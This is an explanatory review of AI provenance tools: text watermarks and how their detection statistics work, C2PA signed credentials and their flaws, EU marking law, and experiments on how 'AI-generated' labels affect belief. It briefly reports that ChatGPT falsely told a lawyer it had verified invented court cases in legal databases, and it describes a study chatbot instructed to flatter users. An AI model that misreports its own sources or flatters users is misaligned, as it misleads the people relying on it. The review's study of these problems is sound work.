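The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If it has 130, z is 4.2, which happens by chance in about one in 100,000 texts. A 20-token text with the same share has 13 green tokens, and z is only 1.3. About one unmarked text in eight would score at least that high, so this result is not good evidence of a watermark.

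The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the tokens are green, a text reaches a z-score of 4 after about 180 tokens. If the wording is so predictable that only 55% are green, it takes 1,600 tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens from a small model. They counted any z above 4 as a detection, a score that unmarked text should produce about three times in 100,000. The detector found 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of the passages it missed had predictable wording, and in many of them the model had reproduced memorized human writing.

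By these figures, the detector is about 33,000 times as likely to flag a passage if the marked model wrote it than if a human did (a likelihood ratio of 98.4% to 0.003%). Few kinds of evidence about authorship are so strong. But a platform that checked 100 million human posts of that length would still wrongly flag about 3,000. Human writing that keeps repeating a phrase can also score too high if the phrase is green, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

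The pattern survives a good deal of editing, but not a complete rewrite. For a stricter version, in which the model never uses red tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a 1,000-token text would still have a z-score of about 6.3 after the worst possible changes to 200 tokens.

### Changing only the source of randomness

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be without the watermark. Newer schemes avoid this. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This scheme belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson.

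When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", it normally uses a random number to choose. Newer watermarking schemes compute that number from the key and the last few words. Over many sentences, "grey" comes up as often as it would without the watermark, but somebody with the key can check whether the word choices match those the key would have produced. Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's live answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs up or down. *BiMark* (2025) keeps the green and red lists but flips a coin to decide which list to favour, so that neither gains on average.

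Newer schemes still need long texts and free choices of wording. As Anthropic points out, there is only one right word to write after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermarking scheme cannot alter the choice. The same is true of much computer code. Watermarks therefore tend to be faintest in the factual answers that most need checking, because a plain statement of which drugs interact leaves the model few choices of wording, while an opinion column leaves it thousands.

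Watermarks also attach to wording, which can come from a different source from the claim. If a pharmacist writes a leaflet in Thai and Claude translates it, the English version carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, yet all the claims are the pharmacist's. If a forum user restates a chatbot's mistake in her own words, her post contains an AI's false claim but no watermark. Anthropic says its detector cannot tell text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The detector also cannot recognise text from another company's model, which would use a different key.

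Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model is watermarking its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of one commercial model, describes a test for how a green-list watermark shifts a model's word choices as the preceding words change. The test works only where more than one next word is reasonably likely, so predictable text is a problem for auditors as well as for watermark detectors.

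### How a file gets a signed credential

Files such as photos, PDFs and Word documents can carry information about themselves, known as metadata. The main format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Suppose Claude produces a chart as an image file. The software writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it and whether AI was involved. It computes a *hash* of the image data, a short string that would almost certainly change if the data did. It adds the hash to the manifest and signs the result with a private key that only Anthropic holds. A certificate links that key to Anthropic, and an outside service can add the time of signing.

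A program called a *validator* later checks the file. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the original, verifies the signature with the matching public key, and checks who issued the certificate. If these checks pass, the reader knows which key signed the manifest and that its statements have not changed since. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), the signature does not certify that the statements are true.

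A missing credential proves very little. Many cameras and programs never add one, and ordinary handling, such as converting a file to another format, can remove it. Microsoft (2026) warns that C2PA does not yet support editing and co-authoring in Office, so a report may lose its credential when a colleague corrects a typo. Text in a chat window has no file to carry metadata.

Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey, done before the European marking rules applied, that found only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labelling. Suppose that half the images on a site are AI-made and that 18% of those have a credential saying so. Finding no such credential on an image would lower the probability that AI made it from 50% to only 45%.

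### History and authenticity

The harshest criticism of C2PA comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), including a researcher at the US National Security Agency, in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They distinguish a file's history from its authenticity, which is whether its content represents the world truthfully. C2PA can provide evidence only about history, and they complain that its promoters have sometimes suggested it can do more.

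They also argue that C2PA does not yet securely establish a file's history. They found that validators could display dates and locations that differed from the originals without any warning, and that two approved validators could give opposite results for the same file. Nikon cancelled a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer got the camera to sign an AI image, but months later one validator still reported the signature as valid. Credentials can also expire. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

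Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right where a forger would have much to gain, though a valid credential is still better evidence of a file's history than an unsigned caption. Engineers can probably fix most of these faults. The January 2026 version of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, though the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. But no repair will make a credential evidence of authenticity. If a company signs a financial report that overstates its profits, the credential will still be valid.

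### Two valid marks that disagree

An image can carry both a credential in its metadata and a watermark in its pixels. The two are supposed to back each other up, but Nemecek and colleagues showed in 2026 that they can contradict each other. The team generated 500 images with an AI model and gave them an invisible watermark. They then attached credentials, some of which disclosed the AI origin while others listed only an edit in a photo program. A validator accepted the credentials that listed only an edit, even though a watermark detector identified the same images as AI-generated.

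Nemecek and colleagues call this an "integrity clash". It can go unnoticed because credential validators and watermark detectors each check only their own type of signal. The researchers know of no service that compares credentials with watermarks.

A watermark and a signed credential could both be accurate. If someone makes an image with AI and then adjusts the colours by hand, a credential that records only the adjustment is true but incomplete. A reader who takes it for the whole history may wrongly conclude that a person made the image. A valid credential is therefore good evidence of the steps it records, but a step's absence from the record is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

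The team proposes running both checks and comparing the results. Their program correctly sorted all 3,500 test images into those with no marks, one mark, two consistent marks or two contradictory ones. It still worked after they compressed the images, cropped them or simulated screenshots. But the test was easier than a newspaper's task would be, because the program knew which company's watermark to look for. The team also signed the credentials with a certificate they had made themselves, so the experiment does not show how often a recognised signer would sign credentials for such a file.

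### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (European Commission, *Article 50*).

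The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not cover source code, very short strings of characters, or standard editing such as correcting grammar.

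A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the code generally requires two layers of marking, in practice signed metadata and a watermark. Text in a chat or on a web page needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. This exemption makes sense given the mathematics above, but a short answer about ibuprofen may well carry no mark.

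Most readers could not check the watermark in a longer answer either. Companies that sign the code must offer free detection tools. However, *EU AI Act* (2026), from another law firm, Orrick, notes that these companies may restrict detectors for chat and web text to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable. The restriction is supposed to last only until better methods appear.

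To check an image, even fact-checkers have had to upload it by hand to each AI provider's system, according to the IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio but not in text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text, and they require both visible notices and hidden marks in a file's metadata.

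### What the companies do

Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have each published an account of how they mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that marking applies worldwide and now covers many models that predate the law. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announced the company's scheme on 2 December, the last day of the transition period.

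| Company | Text | Files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Watermark on all text from supported models | C2PA credential on supported file types | Anyone for files; approved organisations for text |
| Microsoft | Watermark from the underlying AI model | C2PA credential, plus a separate marker in Office files | For text, users of the model provider's own tool |
| Mistral | Watermark always on in Vibe, its assistant, and off by default for developers | C2PA credential on supported file types | Anyone, on a public web page |

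Mistral leaves marking off for developers because some of them will want to add their own marks. This is reasonable, but it means a reader cannot assume that text from a Mistral model on another company's site carries Mistral's watermark. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's marking efforts in August dealt mainly with images and audio.

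A positive result may also show less than it appears to. Mistral warns that its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. Microsoft's Office marker shows that somebody created or edited a file with AI features available, but not that AI wrote any particular sentence. Microsoft also says that provenance information doesn't determine whether content is accurate, and it advises users to review AI text before sharing it.

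### Text that a person has reviewed

Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers labels that readers can see. Organisations and professionals who use AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, a meteorological institute that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it unless an official has checked and approved it first.

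The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) set a fairly demanding standard of review. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spell-check, an automatic check or a quick approval does not count. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find, so that readers know who answers for the text, as defenders of the assurance view would want.

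As a result, the European label means something different from a watermark. A watermark shows that AI chose the words, whether or not anyone checked them. If publishers follow the rules and add labels only where they must, a label shows that AI wrote the text and that nobody properly checked it. Checking makes claims more likely to be true, so such a label should be better evidence about truth than a watermark.

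Several things weaken that evidence. Some publishers will label reviewed text anyway to be safe, and private individuals have no duty to label, so the health forum may be full of unlabeled, unreviewed AI advice. Readers also have to trust the publisher about the review. Freshfields points out that the code requires publishers to document their arrangements for review, but not to keep a record of each text they reviewed.

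### Why origin is not truth

The Commission says that people who know they are dealing with an AI can calibrate their trust in the content. But an origin mark is evidence about a claim's truth only if marked and unmarked claims differ in how often they are true. To calibrate their trust, people must also know which kind is true more often.

Suppose a health forum contains 1,000 claims about medicines, and a perfect detector finds every claim that came from a chatbot.

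| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Unmarked | 420 | 180 | 600 |

On this forum, 90% of the marked claims are true, compared with 70% of the unmarked ones. A reader who believes every claim is right about 780 of them. If she uses the detector, which works perfectly, to reject as false everything an AI wrote and believes the rest, she is right about only 460, the 420 true unmarked claims and the 40 false marked ones. If she instead ignores the marked claims, she avoids 40 false beliefs but misses 360 true ones.

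Of the 780 true claims, 46% carry a mark, compared with 18% of the 220 false ones. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so a mark should have *raised* her confidence in a claim from 78% to 90%.

Rejecting the marked claims would have helped if only 120 of the 400 had been true. She would then have got 700 claims right instead of 540. If 280 had been true, the marked claims would have been as accurate as the rest, and the mark would not have helped her tell true claims from false ones.

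Which case applies to a real reader depends on the AI system, the subject and who wrote the unmarked claims. A chatbot's contributions may be worse than average on a site where only pharmacists post, but the same contributions may be the best on a forum full of rumours. About a third of Claude's answers in the October voting tests were wrong or out of date, so a Claude mark would have been a poor reason to believe a claim about polling places. The drug tests used other systems and gave better results, so no single ratio for "AI-generated" could fit both sets of tests.

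People who want to deceive have good reason to prefer systems that leave no mark. If honest companies mark everything and deceivers avoid marks, a growing share of the deliberate lies will be in unmarked text, and a mark could become a weak sign of good faith. Nobody seems to have measured this yet, but it is a reason not to treat unmarked text as safer than marked text.

If the reader already knows how often a particular system is right on this kind of question, knowing that the system is an AI adds nothing. A watermark can still help her identify the system so she can find its record. But a watermark from Claude does not show what the user asked or whether Claude looked anything up before answering.

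Photographs and recordings need separate treatment because their value as evidence depends on how they were made. A genuine photograph of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood because the water helped to cause the picture. Someone could generate the same image whether or not the street had flooded, so once a viewer learns that AI made it, its likelihood ratio falls to about 1. The street may still be flooded, but the image is no longer evidence of it. Written claims about drugs rarely depend on their origin in this way, because the evidence for them comes from trials and textbooks that either a person or an AI can report.

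### What marks are good for

Defenders of origin marks can accept all of this and reply that marks were never meant to certify truth. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed their watermark mainly to detect and audit the use of AI text. They were concerned about fake news sites, automated accounts that try to influence elections, and students who pass off AI work as their own. They also wanted to help developers keep AI text out of the training data for new models.

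Marks are well suited to measuring how much AI text is in circulation, because an estimate for a large collection can be accurate despite mistakes about individual texts. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 long forum posts and finds one company's watermark in 1,200. If earlier tests showed that the company's detector finds 60% of its text after typical editing, about 2,000 of the posts, or 20%, probably came from its models. Without such tests, she could say only that the share is at least about 12%, since false detections are rare. Neither estimate would include AI text from other companies or from models that do not mark their output.

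Marks can also limit impersonation. If a voter receives a recording in which an election official announces that her polling place has moved, she needs to know whether the official said it. A synthetic-speech watermark would be a strong reason to doubt the recording, and a valid credential from the election office would be a strong reason to believe it, as long as the office keeps its signing key secure. A recording with no marks would give her no evidence either way, unless the office was known to sign everything it released, in which case the missing signature would be suspicious.

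Watermarks and signed credentials help readers decide what to believe most directly when they trace repeated claims to a common source. If two forum posts make the same surprising claim and both carry the same company's watermark, they may not count as two independent sources, though the watermark would not show whether the claim was right. Since companies may restrict text detectors to experts, a reader would probably depend on the forum's operators to run the check and tell her the result.

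## What readers do with AI labels

Readers are more likely to see a label such as "AI-generated" beside a headline or picture than to run a watermark detector. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on how people respond to these labels, and the results seem at first to conflict.

A good way to judge a label is by its effect on *discernment*, which is how much more readers believe true claims than false ones. This is better than measuring only whether the label makes people believe AI content less, since a label that made readers doubt everything would do that too. Suppose readers rate their belief from 0 to 100 and give true posts 70 on average and false posts 40, so their discernment is 30 points. If a label lowers both averages by 10 points, discernment is still 30. If it lowers the average for true posts by 2 points and for false posts by 12, discernment rises to 40.

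A label that lowers belief indiscriminately can still help if it appears mostly on false posts. For example, a feed might have 100 true posts and 100 false ones, with a label on 20 of the true and 60 of the false that lowers belief in each labeled post by 10 points. Average belief then falls by 2 points for the true posts and 6 for the false ones, so discernment across the feed rises by 4. If the label is instead on 60 true posts and 20 false ones, discernment falls by 4. AI posts can be more or less accurate than the rest, as on the health forum in the previous section, so an AI label reliably helps only if it gets people to look harder at what a post says.

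### Headlines and news articles

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 16 headlines, half of them true, to 1,976 Americans in August and September 2023. Each story had a human-written headline and one by ChatGPT, and every participant saw one or the other. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33). The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label hardly changed how well participants told them apart. Putting the same label on human-written headlines lowered their ratings by a similar amount. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, and the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

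Those participants may not be typical, because they had signed up to take paid surveys online. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel that a polling firm recruits at randomly selected addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. Those who saw an AI label at the end rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range, and were slightly less interested in learning more. Seeing this one label did not change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation online. The study had no false version of the article, so it could not measure discernment.

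People also seem to rate reasoning lower when it is labelled as AI-generated. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), participants judged the same arguments, some containing logical fallacies, under different labels that attributed them to a human, an AI or both. Overall, participants most clearly preferred the arguments labelled as human.

### Persuasion and advice

Readers may rate a text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They recruited participants on 1 and 2 July 2024, and 1,601 Americans remained after an attention check. Each read a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected their factual errors. One group was told that an expert AI model had generated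 the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far their views moved. The AI label changed the shift by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). So the AI label might have made messages less persuasive than they were with no label, but probably by less than a fifth. Older participants were an exception, as their views moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

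*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. It had no detectable effect, perhaps because they already knew. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings added that such flattery harms people's relationships.

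The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as sure they had been in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's certainty of being in the right. The team had decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 would be enough to matter.

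### A label that helped false posts

The most worrying result comes from Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the Journal of Science Communication. Between March and May 2024, they asked 433 people in China to read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official science website had debunked. Each post was randomly shown with or without an AI label.

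Participants rated accurate posts 0.209 points lower on a five-point scale when the posts carried the label, but they rated false posts higher. The size of the increase is less clear because the paper gives only a coefficient of −0.922 for false posts. If this is the statistical model's interaction term, as seems likely, the label raised belief in false posts by about 0.71 points and narrowed the gap between accurate and false posts by 0.92, a severe loss in participants' ability to tell them apart.

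Lin and Zhang measured belief with a single question per post, which makes each rating noisy, though noise alone would not move ratings of accurate and false posts in opposite directions. The small number of posts is a bigger weakness, because a peculiarity of one or two of the four false posts could drive the result. They found no sign of this in a statistical check, but they acknowledge that eight posts gave them little power to detect it.

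They suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which helps falsehoods that sound factual, and also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who learns that a machine wrote a post may become less sure of her first impression, good or bad. In a pretest, people had rated the accurate posts above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5, so the label moved both towards the middle of the scale. Either way, the result needs to be repeated with many more posts before it can support a policy.

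### Pictures

Labels are more useful on pictures, since a photograph is evidence of an event only if the event helped to cause it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans across two experiments in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label saying that someone had manipulated the image reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

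Because every post was misleading, any loss of belief counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, therefore tested both true and false claims, pairing them with AI and human-made images. They held focus groups between December 2024 and February 2025, then surveyed 1,354 people. Labels again reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images. But they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. Readers would then doubt a charity's true report of a drought more if it used a labelled AI picture, and a swindler could gain their trust by using a real photograph of a different drought.

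### Why the results differ

| Study | What the label told people | What they judged | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | AI generated it | True and false headlines | Belief fell about equally in both |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT generated the report | One policy article | Perceived accuracy fell, support did not |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model generated it | Corrected policy messages | No significant change |
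| Lin and Zhang | In red, that a detector had found AI text | True and false health posts | Belief fell in true posts and rose in false ones |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | AI generated the image | Misleading images | Belief fell |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI generated the image | True and false claims with images | Belief fell beside labelled images and rose in false claims with human-made ones |

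The wording in the second column matters because people infer a good deal from "AI-generated". Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read a definition first. If the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point drop with no definition. If it said that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had drafted it from the journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect. So readers who get no explanation apparently assume that no person was involved. The word "expert" in the label that Gallegos and colleagues used may have offset some of the distrust this assumption creates.

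Labels can also affect belief without affecting persuasion. The British readers thought the labelled article less accurate, but their support for basic income did not change, probably because one article rarely changes anyone's politics. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked readers how accurate their messages were and found no significant difference there either.

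The researchers had removed errors from the messages, so participants who ignored the label were not falling for false facts. A label that made them resist those messages would have made them less responsive to accurate information. People who worry about AI propaganda have some reason to see the null result on persuasion as a failure of labelling, but the experiment could not show whether labels weaken persuasive messages that contain falsehoods, which would be more useful to know.

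Most of these data are from 2023 and 2024, when AI was less familiar. In the British study, 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of it before the article, which reduced the label's penalty by 0.16 points. Given the average penalty, that implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The penalty may therefore have shrunk since, and researchers should rerun the older experiments before regulators rely on them.

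### What a missing label suggests

When a platform labels some items, readers may conclude that it has checked the others. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect* and first studied it with warnings on false news.

It is partly reasonable for readers to trust a post more because it has no fact-check warning. If half of all posts are false and fact-checkers put a warning on 30% of the false ones, then out of every 100 posts, 50 true and 35 false ones have no warning. An unmarked post is therefore true 59% of the time, up from 50%. But readers are wrong if they assume that fact-checkers looked at every post. They are also wrong if they take a missing AI label as a similar sign of accuracy, since posts without one may be no more accurate.

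Experiments disagree about whether labelling some content as AI-generated makes people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their two experiments. In the second, the estimate was 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did find the effect for false claims with human-made pictures. The results may differ because the lack of a label on a photograph suggests that the event really happened, while on a headline it suggests only that a person wrote the text.

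Explaining a labelling policy to readers may not prevent the implied truth effect of credibility warnings. The effect persisted after such explanations in earlier work reviewed by Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They also describe an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. Readers evidently interpret a label by comparing it with the content around it.

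Mitrevska and colleagues consider labeling human-made content too, so that readers stop treating a missing label as an endorsement. But Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece that TIME published in August, that watermarks and detectors may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. For example, somebody could post a photograph of a flooded street that carries a valid credential from the camera, but with a caption that gives the wrong city. Viewers might assume that the credential also covers the caption.

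The experiment with human-made pictures makes this fear credible, but it doesn't show whether labels do more harm than good. That depends on how much misinformation uses AI images and how much of that is labelled. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of false posts use labelled AI images, and that labels lower belief in those posts by 8 points while raising belief in the rest by 3. Average belief in false posts then rises by 0.25 points (−2 + 2.25). If half of the false posts use labelled AI images, it falls by 2.5 points. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers. The objection is strongest where only some AI images are labelled, which will be the case while some AI systems add no marks.

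### Labels as honesty

Defenders of labels can say that all these experiments test the wrong thing, because some readers want labels so that they aren't misled about who is speaking, not to help them judge what is true. A widower who posts on a bereavement forum may want to know whether the sympathetic replies come from people, even if every word in them is sensible. A newspaper subscriber may want to pay for human reporting.

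By this standard the labels on policy messages worked well. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. Nearly everyone who saw a label knew what it said and believed it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the same experiment, suggests that labels may help people make more informed choices about what they read, but that persuasion requires other safeguards, such as teaching media literacy.

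I find no good answer to this defence in the experiments, because a person can be entitled to know a fact even if it does not change her mind.

 

A label can be accurate and still mislead. If a newspaper puts "AI-generated" on an article that a journalist wrote and AI polished, many readers will wrongly conclude that no journalist was involved. To avoid this, the label would have to say what the AI did and who checked the result.

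In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a paragraph describing the AI's role and the human review. Only the paragraph lowered trust, even though it said that human editors had reviewed the article. This fits poorly with the finding that milder definitions remove the penalty, but with so few people the result may not replicate. About two thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

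Participants could also use a token to see the source behind an article. They did this least often with no disclosure, more often after a one-line disclosure and most often after the paragraph-long one. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that labels could lead readers to evaluate content, but a token revealed only the source's headline and logo, and interviews suggested that participants looked mainly because the topic interested them.

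Disclosure can also hurt creators. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, cites findings that people engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. If creators who disclose lose readers and those who don't disclose keep theirs, a rule that relies on self-disclosure will gradually put honest creators at a disadvantage.

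### Labels about accuracy

For readers who want to know what is true, a label about accuracy is much more useful than one about origin. In Altay and Gilardi's study, one group saw "False" labels on all the false headlines. These labels lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on the true ones. Without labels, readers rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Accuracy labels widened that gap to about 1.9 points, while AI labels left it roughly unchanged.

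The advantage of a "False" label over an "AI-Generated" label was smaller for misleading images. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "False" label reduced belief by 0.23 standard deviations, which was not significantly more than the 0.14 for "AI-Generated". That makes sense if people infer that the event shown in a fabricated picture was also fabricated.

Labelling false claims is difficult because somebody must first find out which claims are false. Software can add an origin label as it generates the text, whereas a fact-checker may need hours to check one claim. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the work with a display that shows how much verified evidence supports a text. In a test with 81 people, participants with no signal rated fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily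 be due to chance. With the display, they rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the fabricated ones, a very large effect by the standards of this research.

However, the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. The experiment shows that people will follow a reliable signal, and presumably they would follow an unreliable one too. When Zhang and colleagues tested the actual software on 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, its full score ranked a randomly chosen false answer below a true one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting supporting web pages did no better than chance, since many pages repeat popular misconceptions. Asking the model the same question five times and looking for contradictions worked somewhat better, at 60%.

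A label could instead give the system's record, for example that in October it wrongly answered one in four questions about voting. This would require testing each system regularly but not checking every claim, and it would tell readers far more than "AI-generated". None of these experiments tested such a label. Its effect may be modest, since people who had learned to trust the flattering chatbot less were still influenced by what it told them.

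## How well people can judge AI claims

Most AI answers come without a label showing how accurate the system has been, so readers judge them with the habits they use for other sources. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025) examines five of these habits. People ask whether a source has authority, whether it sounds like an expert, whether its claims are plausible, whether it is right about things they already know, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that none of these tests gives a good reason to believe a chatbot, though plausibility can expose absurd claims. He accepts that people might find other tests, or combine these, so he doesn't rule out trusting one.

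His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which could not look anything up. Today's chatbots search the web, link to pages and sometimes answer "I don't know". These changes address some of his objections better than others.

### Authority

Readers rely on authority when they believe a hospital's page about warfarin more readily than an anonymous blog. The hospital employs people who know the subject and want to get it right. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority in this way because it has no concern for truth. It models what people say, not the world they are talking about. He compares it to a program that learned chess from everything people have written about the game, including the gossip. Such a program might play well for a while, then output an illegal move or a story about Bobby Fischer.

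In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not access.

An AI system's lack of concern for truth does not settle whether its claims can be trusted, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either and people can still rely on its readings. Magnus argues more convincingly that a system trained only on text will go wrong in unpredictable ways. That was a fair description of ChatGPT 3.5, but it is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved famous theorems and can look up the day's news.

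*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots with web search for two weeks in February 2026. The test used 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about BBC stories, most published within the past day. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, and the best reached 95.6%. The best systems scored 11–13% lower when they had no options to choose from. The BBC is unusually easy to find online, so results for a small local paper would probably be worse.

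Over 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot failed to find the right page. When it found the page, it almost always answered correctly. Readers therefore have reason to consider the authority of the pages a chatbot used as well as the chatbot's own record.

Survey results differ on how much people trust AI chatbots. In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In a 2026 survey described in Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, only 6% of people in the UK said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with a fifth of people globally. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the results probably differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

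### Plausible style

Someone who talks like a physicist probably knows some physics. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *interactional expertise*, or fluency in a field's language, from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work. Some people have the first without the second, but most pick up a good deal of the subject while learning to talk about it. A reader who can't assess the physics can therefore treat fluency as weak evidence of knowledge.

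Magnus points out that chatbots break this connection, because their training makes their text resemble expert writing whether or not the content is true. This objection holds at least as well today, since newer models write better. Georgia's public broadcaster, one of 22 that took part in a large test of AI answers about the news, complained of text that had the confident tone of a polished news article but no journalistic rigour behind it.

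Readers don't reliably notice when AI has changed a text, either. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020. The 214 participants rated the posts, then guessed which ones AI had altered, and were right 49% of the time. On average, the rewriting made no detectable difference to trust. But trust ratings were higher for posts rewritten with a prompt that also told the model to add a new idea, which the post's author had neither supplied nor checked. The same prompt asked for a more exciting post, so the livelier writing may explain the higher ratings.

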